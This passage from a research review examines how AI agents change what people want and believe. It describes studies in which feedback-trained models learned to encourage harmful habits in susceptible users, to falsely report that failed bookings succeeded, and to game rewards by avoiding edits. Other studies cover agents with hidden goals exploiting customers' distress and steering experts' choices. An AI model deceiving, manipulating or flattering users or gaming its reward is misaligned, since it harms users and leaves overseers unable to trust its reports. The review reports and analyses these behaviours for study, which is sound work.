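An agent can also try to improve teamwork without doing any of the work. In *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, Gupta and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned more than 500 online workers to nearly 170 teams of three or four. Most teams received one of four automated prompts, and the rest received none.

| What the prompt did | Result |
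|---|---|
| Asked members to discuss their skills and how to use them | Better collective performance |
| Asked them to discuss whether to divide the work and agree who would do what | No effect |
| Asked them to discuss assignments, gaps and conflicts, and tick off finished work | Weaker strategy, which indirectly lowered performance |
| Showed each member's share of the effort in real time | Less total effort, which indirectly lowered performance |

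The effort display failed even though it seems like the most obvious remedy for people who let others do the work. It may have failed because it also shows diligent members that others are doing less, and they may cut back to match. The third prompt may simply have taken up time and attention. The trial wasn't designed to test either explanation. Researchers still dispute the average effect of nudges, even on individuals.

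### When an agent invites people to lean on it

Both live experiments and simulations show that agents which always cooperate may do little to make people cooperate in a public goods game, but this doesn't hold in every setting. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite other models in which a few unconditional cooperators are enough to stabilise cooperation, and an experiment on repeated dilemmas in which players who kept cooperating stabilised cooperation among the others. Thirty rounds with real people don't measure the same thing as 10,000 generations of simulated ones, and Han, Leibo and colleagues consider it an open problem how to connect short experiments with models of long-run change.

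Unlike simulated players, people also respond to whether a partner is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) report in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people often cooperate less with partners they know to be artificial and feel less guilty about exploiting them. In one experiment they describe, bots were better than humans at getting partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were playing with bots. A copying agent might therefore be less effective with people than in simulations. Bots that offered people a chance to drop uncooperative neighbours still worked when people knew they were bots, possibly because this approach didn't depend on anyone feeling obliged to a machine.

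Apart from such feelings, the main question for a designer is how much a person's contribution changes what she gets once the agent is there. Suppose an agent helps the five managers with their reference calls. If it makes whatever calls they leave undone, each manager can skip hers and lose nothing. If it instead makes one call for every call a manager makes, a manager who skips hers also loses the agent's help, so she has a reason to make them. The matching agent may make fewer calls, and it makes none on a day when every manager is too busy to call, so a designer who needs all the calls made might still prefer the first agent.

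## How training can reward an agent for changing people

An agent that works with a person for long enough can change what they want as well as what they do, and ordinary training can reward it for this. Suppose a developer scores a purchasing agent by how satisfied a manager is with its work. The agent can raise its score by finding better suppliers, but also by getting the manager to care less about supplier references, which are slow to obtain, and more about quick delivery, which is easy to arrange. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and the score doesn't depend on how the agent satisfied the manager.

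### A reward function that the agent can change

Most training methods assume that what a person wants stays the same. Even an assistance game, in which the agent has to find out what she wants, usually treats the answer as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

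- the possible situations $S$
- the person's possible cognitive states $\Theta$, which include anything that affects how she judges an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood
- the agent's possible actions $A$
- a rule for what happens next, $P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$

The agent's action $a_t$ affects both the next situation and the person's next cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, so it can change how she judges everything afterwards.

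A designer could instead treat $\theta$ as one more feature of the situation and keep a single reward function that depends on it. The natural way to do this is to score each step by what the person wants at that moment, but that assumes an answer to the hardest question, that of which reward functions should count. In a DR-MDP, any of her reward functions can score any step, including steps at which she wanted something else, so the designer has to choose explicitly. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

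In one example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would now score each exposure at −100, but after one exposure he becomes a believer and scores each one at +100. If the agent adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, its total is −100 after the first and positive from the third exposure onward. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this is wrong, because they might be the same if the agent were teaching Bob well by getting him through his first lessons on an instrument he hates.

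### How a longer horizon can make changing someone pay

In a milder example, whether the agent gains by changing a person's taste depends on the horizon. A viewer likes documentaries, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each one it shows her. If it shows her quiz shows instead, she doesn't enjoy the first, so the reward is 0, but she acquires a taste for them, and each later one gives a reward of 2. Judged by her original taste, they would all score 0. Over $T$ steps, the total reward is $T$ for documentaries and $2(T-1)$ for quiz shows, so the agent gets more reward by changing her taste when $T$ is greater than 2.

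| Steps | Documentaries | Quiz shows, by her taste at the time | Quiz shows, by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 0 |

The new taste needn't be much easier to satisfy. If each later quiz show earned only 1.1, changing her taste would still give the agent more total reward after 11 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the agent can earn more per step on average after the change than it could without the change, changing the person becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

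A short horizon removes this incentive, and an agent also can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than it trains on. But an agent with a short horizon also ignores harm that comes later. Suppose an honest headline earns a reward of 1 and clickbait earns 1.5. After the first piece of clickbait, the viewer trusts the agent less, and from then on clickbait earns 0.5 and honest headlines earn 0.25. An agent that counts only the current step always picks clickbait and earns 6 over ten steps, while honest headlines would have earned 10. An agent that looked three steps ahead would start with honest headlines, but it would also change the other viewer's taste to quiz shows. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

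### Which of a person's preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user can change. The table applies them to the viewer over ten steps. It assumes that her taste wouldn't change without the agent, and that with her new taste she would score documentaries at 0 and, in retrospect, even the first quiz show at 2.

| Whose judgement counts | Documentaries | Quiz shows | What the agent shows |
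|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each step (real-time reward) | 10 | 18 | Quiz shows |
| Her taste at the end (final reward) | 10 | 20 | Quiz shows |
| Her taste at the start (initial reward) | 10 | 0 | Documentaries |
| The taste she would have had without the agent (natural shifts) | 10 | 0 | Documentaries |
| Her taste at each step, which the agent may not alter (constrained) | 10 | Forbidden | Documentaries |
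| Her taste at the current step only (myopic) | 1 | 0 | Documentaries |
| One taste that the designer picks (privileged) | 10 or 0 | 0 or 20 | Depends on the designer |
| Every taste she could have (unanimity) | Allowed | Allowed | Either |

Real-time reward, which resembles how recommenders learn from clicks, gives the agent a reason to change the viewer. Final reward gives it a stronger reason. Final reward favours quiz shows even when there is only one step, because the viewer scores the quiz show at 2 once she has acquired the taste, while a documentary would have scored 1. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, since people rate a response after it has affected them. A response can therefore score well by flattering or persuading the rater.

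Judging by the viewer's initial taste can trap her in it, even though it looks safer. If an earlier recommender had hooked her on quiz shows, the agent would keep showing them and might steer her back if she lost interest. Asking her again wouldn't help, because she would say she wanted more of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question.

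An agent trained to satisfy a person's initial preferences can also have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that maximises his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he later values that life at −10 per step. The same can happen when a designer picks one reward function as the right one, even if the choice is wise.

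An agent with the natural-shifts or constrained objective doesn't try to help people improve beyond how they would have developed anyway. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The constraint is so strict that in most of the paper's examples it only allows the agent to do nothing. A myopic agent leaves the viewer's taste alone but recommends clickbait.

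Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among those policies, the agent picks one whose score can't be raised under one reward function without lowering it under another. If the programmes suited to each of the viewer's tastes scored −2 under the other, no mixture would satisfy both, and the agent would have to show her nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and think that if no action is good under every reward function, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

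But unanimity can also permit too much, because the rule compares the agent only with having no agent. In the original example, the programmes that suit one taste are no worse than nothing by the other, so the rule lets the agent change the viewer's taste. But by her original taste, the quiz shows she ends up with are much worse than the documentaries she could have had.

### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

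In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback makes language models manipulative. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make responses with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, then used the updated model for the next round. Across four settings and about 128,000 opening prompts, the model learned to get good ratings in harmful ways.

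| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users want support for harmful habits, such as drug use | Encourage the habits |
| Users want to book a trip, but the booking tool fails without their seeing it | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Users ask political questions that reveal their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

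The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the setting about harmful habits, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The susceptible users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and give everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

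Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who tried the model with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of missing them all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

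The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

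The experiments can't show how often real people reward harmful responses, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. They also provide more evidence of exploiting people than of changing their preferences, since the users with harmful habits already wanted encouragement. The unsure users are a closer example of changed preferences, but the researchers describe these users' feedback as unrealistic. Manipulation appeared even with a very short horizon, as each conversation lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon would make the manipulation worse.

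### Feedback from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, so OpenAI launched it. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

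In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But the argument about horizons implies that it could also strengthen the incentive to change what satisfies them.

A trial at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback better. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted heart reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

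| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an agent may have the most opportunity to affect what people want. But hearts are rare, and a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The trial also didn't measure whether users changed.

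Developers can now repeat this kind of training several times a day. In the post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates its coding model from users' responses as often as every five hours. In a trial, this reduced dissatisfied replies by about 3%. However, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. An agent may therefore ask questions for reasons unrelated to the value of the answers. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and corrected the reward.

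Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people with work to do are less forgiving than simulated users. That is reasonable when an agent writes code that doesn't run. But being less forgiving wouldn't protect users from an agent that lowered their standards, because they would stop complaining.

Other recent experiments show how an agent can win approval at people's expense without changing what they want. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Misbehaviour such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons, often from a low level. One model misrepresented products in 2.28% of its sales pitches before training and 2.60% after. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

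A model can also target vulnerable people without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted it, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument. One told a customer that being short of money was a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Among the nine open-source models, the hidden goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who mentioned money trouble than for those who said money was no issue. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can apparently prevent this behaviour. The customers were scripted, so the study doesn't show how many people would have taken the voucher.

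### Penalising or limiting changes in preference

A designer can subtract a penalty when an agent changes someone's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure the change as

$$D = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}_t(u_t^{\pi}) - \hat{r}_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

Here $u_t^{\pi}$ is the person's preferences at step $t$ if she uses the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences if they change in a way the designer trusts, for example as they would if she saw random recommendations. The function $\hat{r}_t$ measures how much she would value the item she picked. So $D$ is large when she enjoys what she picks only because the recommender changed her.

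For the viewer, $D$ is 0 with documentaries and 18 with quiz shows. If the designer subtracts $\lambda D$ from the real-time reward, the reward for quiz shows is $18 - 18\lambda$, and the agent keeps to documentaries when $\lambda$ is above about 0.44.

To estimate $D$ before releasing a recommender, the researchers train a model on people's past choices and use it to predict how their preferences would develop. In simulations, its predictions were almost as good as if it had known the true rules by which preferences changed. By the researchers' measure, a recommender with a long horizon did 35% worse than a myopic one, which did 40% worse than one with the penalty. This fits the theory that a short horizon helps but isn't enough. But all the users were simulated, and the penalty also applies to good changes, such as when a recommender introduces someone to opera and she comes to love it.

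Kanwal and Tran would give an agent a budget for changing a person's preferences, limiting both the total shift and the shift in any one step, compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline for a teaching program might be a human tutor, which would leave the program room to teach. They would also require the person to endorse the outcome in retrospect, but that requirement can fail in the same way as final reward, so the budget has to provide most of the protection.

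They don't specify what unit to measure preferences in or how large the budget should be. A designer would also have to apply the budget to each person separately, because if an agent shifted 2% of its users by 10 units and left the rest alone, the average shift would be only 0.2 units.

### Rewarding an agent for enlarging what a person can do

Another approach doesn't use the person's satisfaction at all. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an agent to increase a person's empowerment, which is her ability to affect what happens. Researchers usually define empowerment as

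$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

where $a$ is her next $n$ actions and $s_{t+n}$ is the resulting situation. The mutual information $I$ measures how much her actions determine that situation. If she can choose freely among four outcomes, her empowerment is 2 bits. If everything she does leads to the same outcome, it is 0. The agent doesn't need to know which outcome she wants, so it gains nothing by changing her mind.

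Ellis and colleagues apply this to programming with an assistant that writes the code almost anyone would write next and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train it, they use a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of a human-written program is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The combined probability is 0.65 after three pieces and 0.19 after four, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after three.

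In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. They also deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. This is good evidence that such an assistant is useful to programmers, but the study didn't test whether it changes people's preferences.

Maximising empowerment removes a reason for an agent to change people, but it doesn't discourage the agent from changing them. A viewer who has come to love quiz shows could still choose a documentary, so her empowerment would be unchanged. Kanwal and Tran argue that an agent should also preserve a person's flexibility to change her beliefs and preferences, which is harder to measure than her control over a program. People also sometimes want fewer options. If someone sets her phone to lock its apps at ten, an agent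 that maximised her options would unlock them.

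## What has been measured about AI influence on people

Most of the evidence that training can reward an agent for changing people comes from simulated users. Researchers have also measured how much AI changes what real people choose and believe, usually in sessions of an hour or less and occasionally over weeks. Single conversations can have large effects, especially when people haven't yet made up their minds. But in an eight-week experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's political opinions hardly changed them.

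### Analysts whose agents had a hidden preference

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The experiment it summarises, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested that assumption. Fifty analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had raised productivity on a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

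The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. For each of these four choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that anyone had assigned the agent a preference.

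The coin flip makes the result easy to interpret, because if the agent had given its own opinion, agreement might only have meant that it and the analyst both recognised a good method. An analyst who ignored a coin flip would agree with it half the time, but these analysts agreed 86% of the time. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report on the experiment, gives the agreement for each choice, which ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity.

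Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched 60% of the time when the agent took the other side and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Few of the switches made when the agent disagreed would therefore have happened without its opposition.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. With so few people, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The researchers suggest that the recommendation depended more on the estimate and on the threshold the cooperative had set for success.

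But the analysts had produced that estimate using methods the agent had persuaded them to use. The agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% figure may be too high, since it comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people. Still, it suggests how an agent could affect a decision without persuading people about the decision itself, by influencing a series of technical choices that nobody thinks of as the decision.

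### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced those people about as much as the others. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A supervisor who asked these analysts to explain their reasoning would have heard good reasons, with little sign that they came from the agent.

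Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Going along would be reasonable, since both options were defensible and the cooperative didn't exist. Giving the analysts a similar task without an agent could help show which happened, because those who had been persuaded should choose the same method again, while those who had gone along might not.

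Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this task, but it could become a problem if many people use the same model. Suppose five research teams each choose between two equally good methods. If they choose independently, all five will pick the same one about 6% of the time. If each follows the same agent 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time. Readers of the five reports could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

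That calculation assumes that agents in ordinary use push as hard as these did, and they may not. The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. They also tested only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late makes it easier to choose an analysis that fits the data, but a 72-point effect is too large to explain that way.

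The experiment is also weak evidence of augmentation. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used one, and six of the 11 made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the differences.

### Advice to pick the worse option

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better, so choosing the other meant giving up money for nothing. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who picked it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30.

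The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers told people that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. The result suggests that people follow an AI even when something is at stake, though they might check more carefully before investing their savings than they do in an online experiment.

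### Attempts at manipulation and their success

Herdağdelen and colleagues told their agents to argue honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also tested a model told to manipulate people. The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

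The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, rated their view from 0 to 100, and then did one of three things:

- read a set of cards that mostly argued for one side
- chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over but instructions not to deceive them or invent facts
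- chatted with the same model when it had the hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics

After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants rated their view again. They could then act on it, for instance by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

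Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model being tested had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% even when that model had only the hidden goal.

The table shows how the two versions affected people. "Hardened" means someone moved further in the direction they already leaned, and "reversed" means they changed sides.

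| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions hardened and reversed more views, and got more people to sign a petition | No detectable difference |
| Investment | Both versions hardened and reversed more views, and got more people to invest their bonus | More hardened views, but no detectable difference in reversals or investing |
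| Health | The version with only a goal hardened fewer views; the manipulative version reversed more | More reversed views |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model attempts manipulation doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds. The evidence is strongest in the policy conversations, where manipulative tactics were more than three times as common in one version as in the other, but both versions worked about equally well. In the other two topics, telling the model to manipulate sometimes made it more effective, but the researchers didn't count tactics there. Their conclusion suggests that a model with a hidden goal can get much of the same effect through ordinary one-sided argument, which a test for manipulative tactics alone wouldn't detect.

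People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it vilified other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

The overall effects are also harder to interpret because the conversations were compared with cards that were one-sided too. The experiments therefore measure how much more effect a conversation has than a one-sided text, not its total effect. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this may partly explain why the model seemed weak on that topic. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health.

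Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the US or the UK, 22 showed a significant difference. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less. A developer who tested a model only on Americans, or asked only about beliefs, could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere. Each participant had only one short conversation, so the study didn't measure how the same model would affect someone who talked to it every day.

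### Open arguments and how long they last

People's political opinions also move when they knowingly argue with AI. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a chatbot shifted Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland shifted opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one person in ten in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the US. The experiments measured survey answers, not votes. In follow-ups a month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the US.

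In those experiments, chatbots that weren't allowed to use facts were far less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) found the same when AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 14 points when the chatbot kept its replies short, and by about 12 when it had no instructions to persuade and just supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither version differed detectably from the standard one. Only the version that avoided evidence did clearly worse. An agent can therefore change what people believe without trying to persuade them, by choosing which claims they see, and those claims don't have to be true. Most of the claims that researchers checked in the election experiments were accurate, but chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

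AI may be better at making people doubt their opinions than at reinforcing them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to strengthen some people's views on issues such as housing and immigration and to weaken other people's. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never raised it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the DeepMind study, in which the model hardened people's views on policy, because that study measured support rather than confidence. Someone can move from 60 to 70 on a scale of support without feeling surer of their position.

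*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute that covered nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and got people to give more real money to charity.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people discussed the topic with the chatbot. Outside a study, the topic usually comes up only if the person raises it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this more realistic situation by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot.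 The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect, at 0.034 standard deviations, may not be distinguishable from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, but an effect this small would still be hard to detect.

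We also can't tell from the average why the effect was small. The average shift would be about 1 point if the covert arguments were as powerful as the open conversation but only one person in 20 raised the topic. It would be the same if everyone heard the arguments but they were 20 times weaker. The first explanation would be much less reassuring about a chatbot that people use specifically to discuss politics.

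The open conversation may look stronger partly because it came at the end, when any effect was still fresh. But the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. If the effect faded as fast as those in the US election experiments, about 7 of the 21 points would remain after a month.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. Tadepalli similarly argues that if AI persuades people better than experts do, campaigns and intelligence agencies should be using it successfully, and he finds no evidence that they are. This is a fair challenge to anyone who extrapolates from a 20-minute experiment to an election, but a small effect could matter and still be hard to see in the real world. A 1-point shift among 50 million users would be half a million people, and no poll would reliably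 detect it.

### Distorted beliefs in everyday use

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied ordinary conversations with Claude, in which nobody had told the AI to promote anything. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy to look for signs that the AI might distort what people believed, valued or did.

Anthropic found no meaningful sign of disempowerment in the vast majority of the AI conversations it studied. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs about reality, in roughly one conversation in 1,300, or about 1,150 in the sample. Distorted value judgements came next. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for distorted actions as one in 6,000, or about 250 conversations. Some users asked what to do about a personal decision, received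 a complete script and appeared to follow it word for word.

These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one severe distortion of belief within a year. But the risk is probably concentrated among people who are in crisis or already hold unusual beliefs. In that case far fewer people would be affected, but each much more often.

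The researchers also found that such conversations became more common over time, possibly because Claude was getting worse, people were bringing it more personal problems, or both. The tool identified only the potential for harm. It had no data on people after the conversation ended and no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have reached the same belief or decision without Claude.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement, which is the most worrying result for developers who train on such ratings. Earlier experiments showed that a model trained on feedback could learn to single out the few simulated users who rewarded harmful responses, and here real users also seem to be rewarding potentially harmful ones. However, users gave these ratings soon after the response and may think differently once they have acted on it.

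Some of the effects that matter most, such as growing reliance on a chatbot, may build up only over months. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes research at the UK AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants and reports that AI systems can persuade people, deceive them and create addictive relationships. Usage records are a poor way to measure such effects, because people who are lonely or struggling may turn to chatbots more. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots or amounts of use, and follow them long enough for the effects to appear.

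### Why the effects differ so much

An AI shifted choices by 72 points in one experiment and opinions by 1 point in another. This is probably partly because experts have weak preferences about statistics and citizens have strong ones about politics, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Did people already have a view? | Did the AI openly argue its case? | Effect, in percentage points |
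|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' choice of method | Some did | Yes, but they didn't know its preference was random | 72 |
| Analysts who had stated a preference | Yes, though only just | Same | 53 |
| One open political conversation | Yes | Yes | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert political argument | Yes | No | 1 |

The last two rows come from the same experiment and concern the same kind of opinion, so the difference between them can't be due to how settled people's views were. They differ in whether the AI argued its case to people directly. The analysts' agents did, and hid only where their preferences came from. In that respect, the analysts' experiment is more like the open political conversation than the covert one, and most of the remaining gap may reflect how firmly people held their views. An experiment could test this by comparing open and covert arguments about both technical methods and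 political opinions.

The large effects probably better predict how much an agent that works alongside someone will influence them. The choices it might influence are already part of the job, so it doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up. When the purchasing manager's agent recommends how to weigh price against delivery time, she needs an answer that afternoon and has probably never formed an opinion about the tradeoff.

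The analysts worked with their agent for only about an hour, so it is much less clear how long such influence would last. The drivers who met the same autonomous car dozens of times learned to get past it, but they could see what it was doing to them. The analysts were choosing between two defensible options, so no bad result would reveal that the agent had steered them, and they might go on following it for years.

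## Where acceptable influence ends and how designs can respect the limit

Measuring an agent's influence doesn't show whether the influence is acceptable, since a good teacher and a swindler can change someone's choice by the same amount. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, but designers can use their accounts to decide which features to build in or leave out. EU law also bans manipulative AI, but only where significant harm is likely.

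### The argument for nudging

Defenders of nudging often argue as follows:

1. Someone has to present the options in one way or another.
2. Every way of presenting them influences the choice.
3. People remain free to choose whatever they like.
4. So it is best to present the options in the way that serves them.

The first two premises are hard to deny. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose it more often when they hear the survival rate. Giving both figures doesn't solve the problem, because one has to come first.

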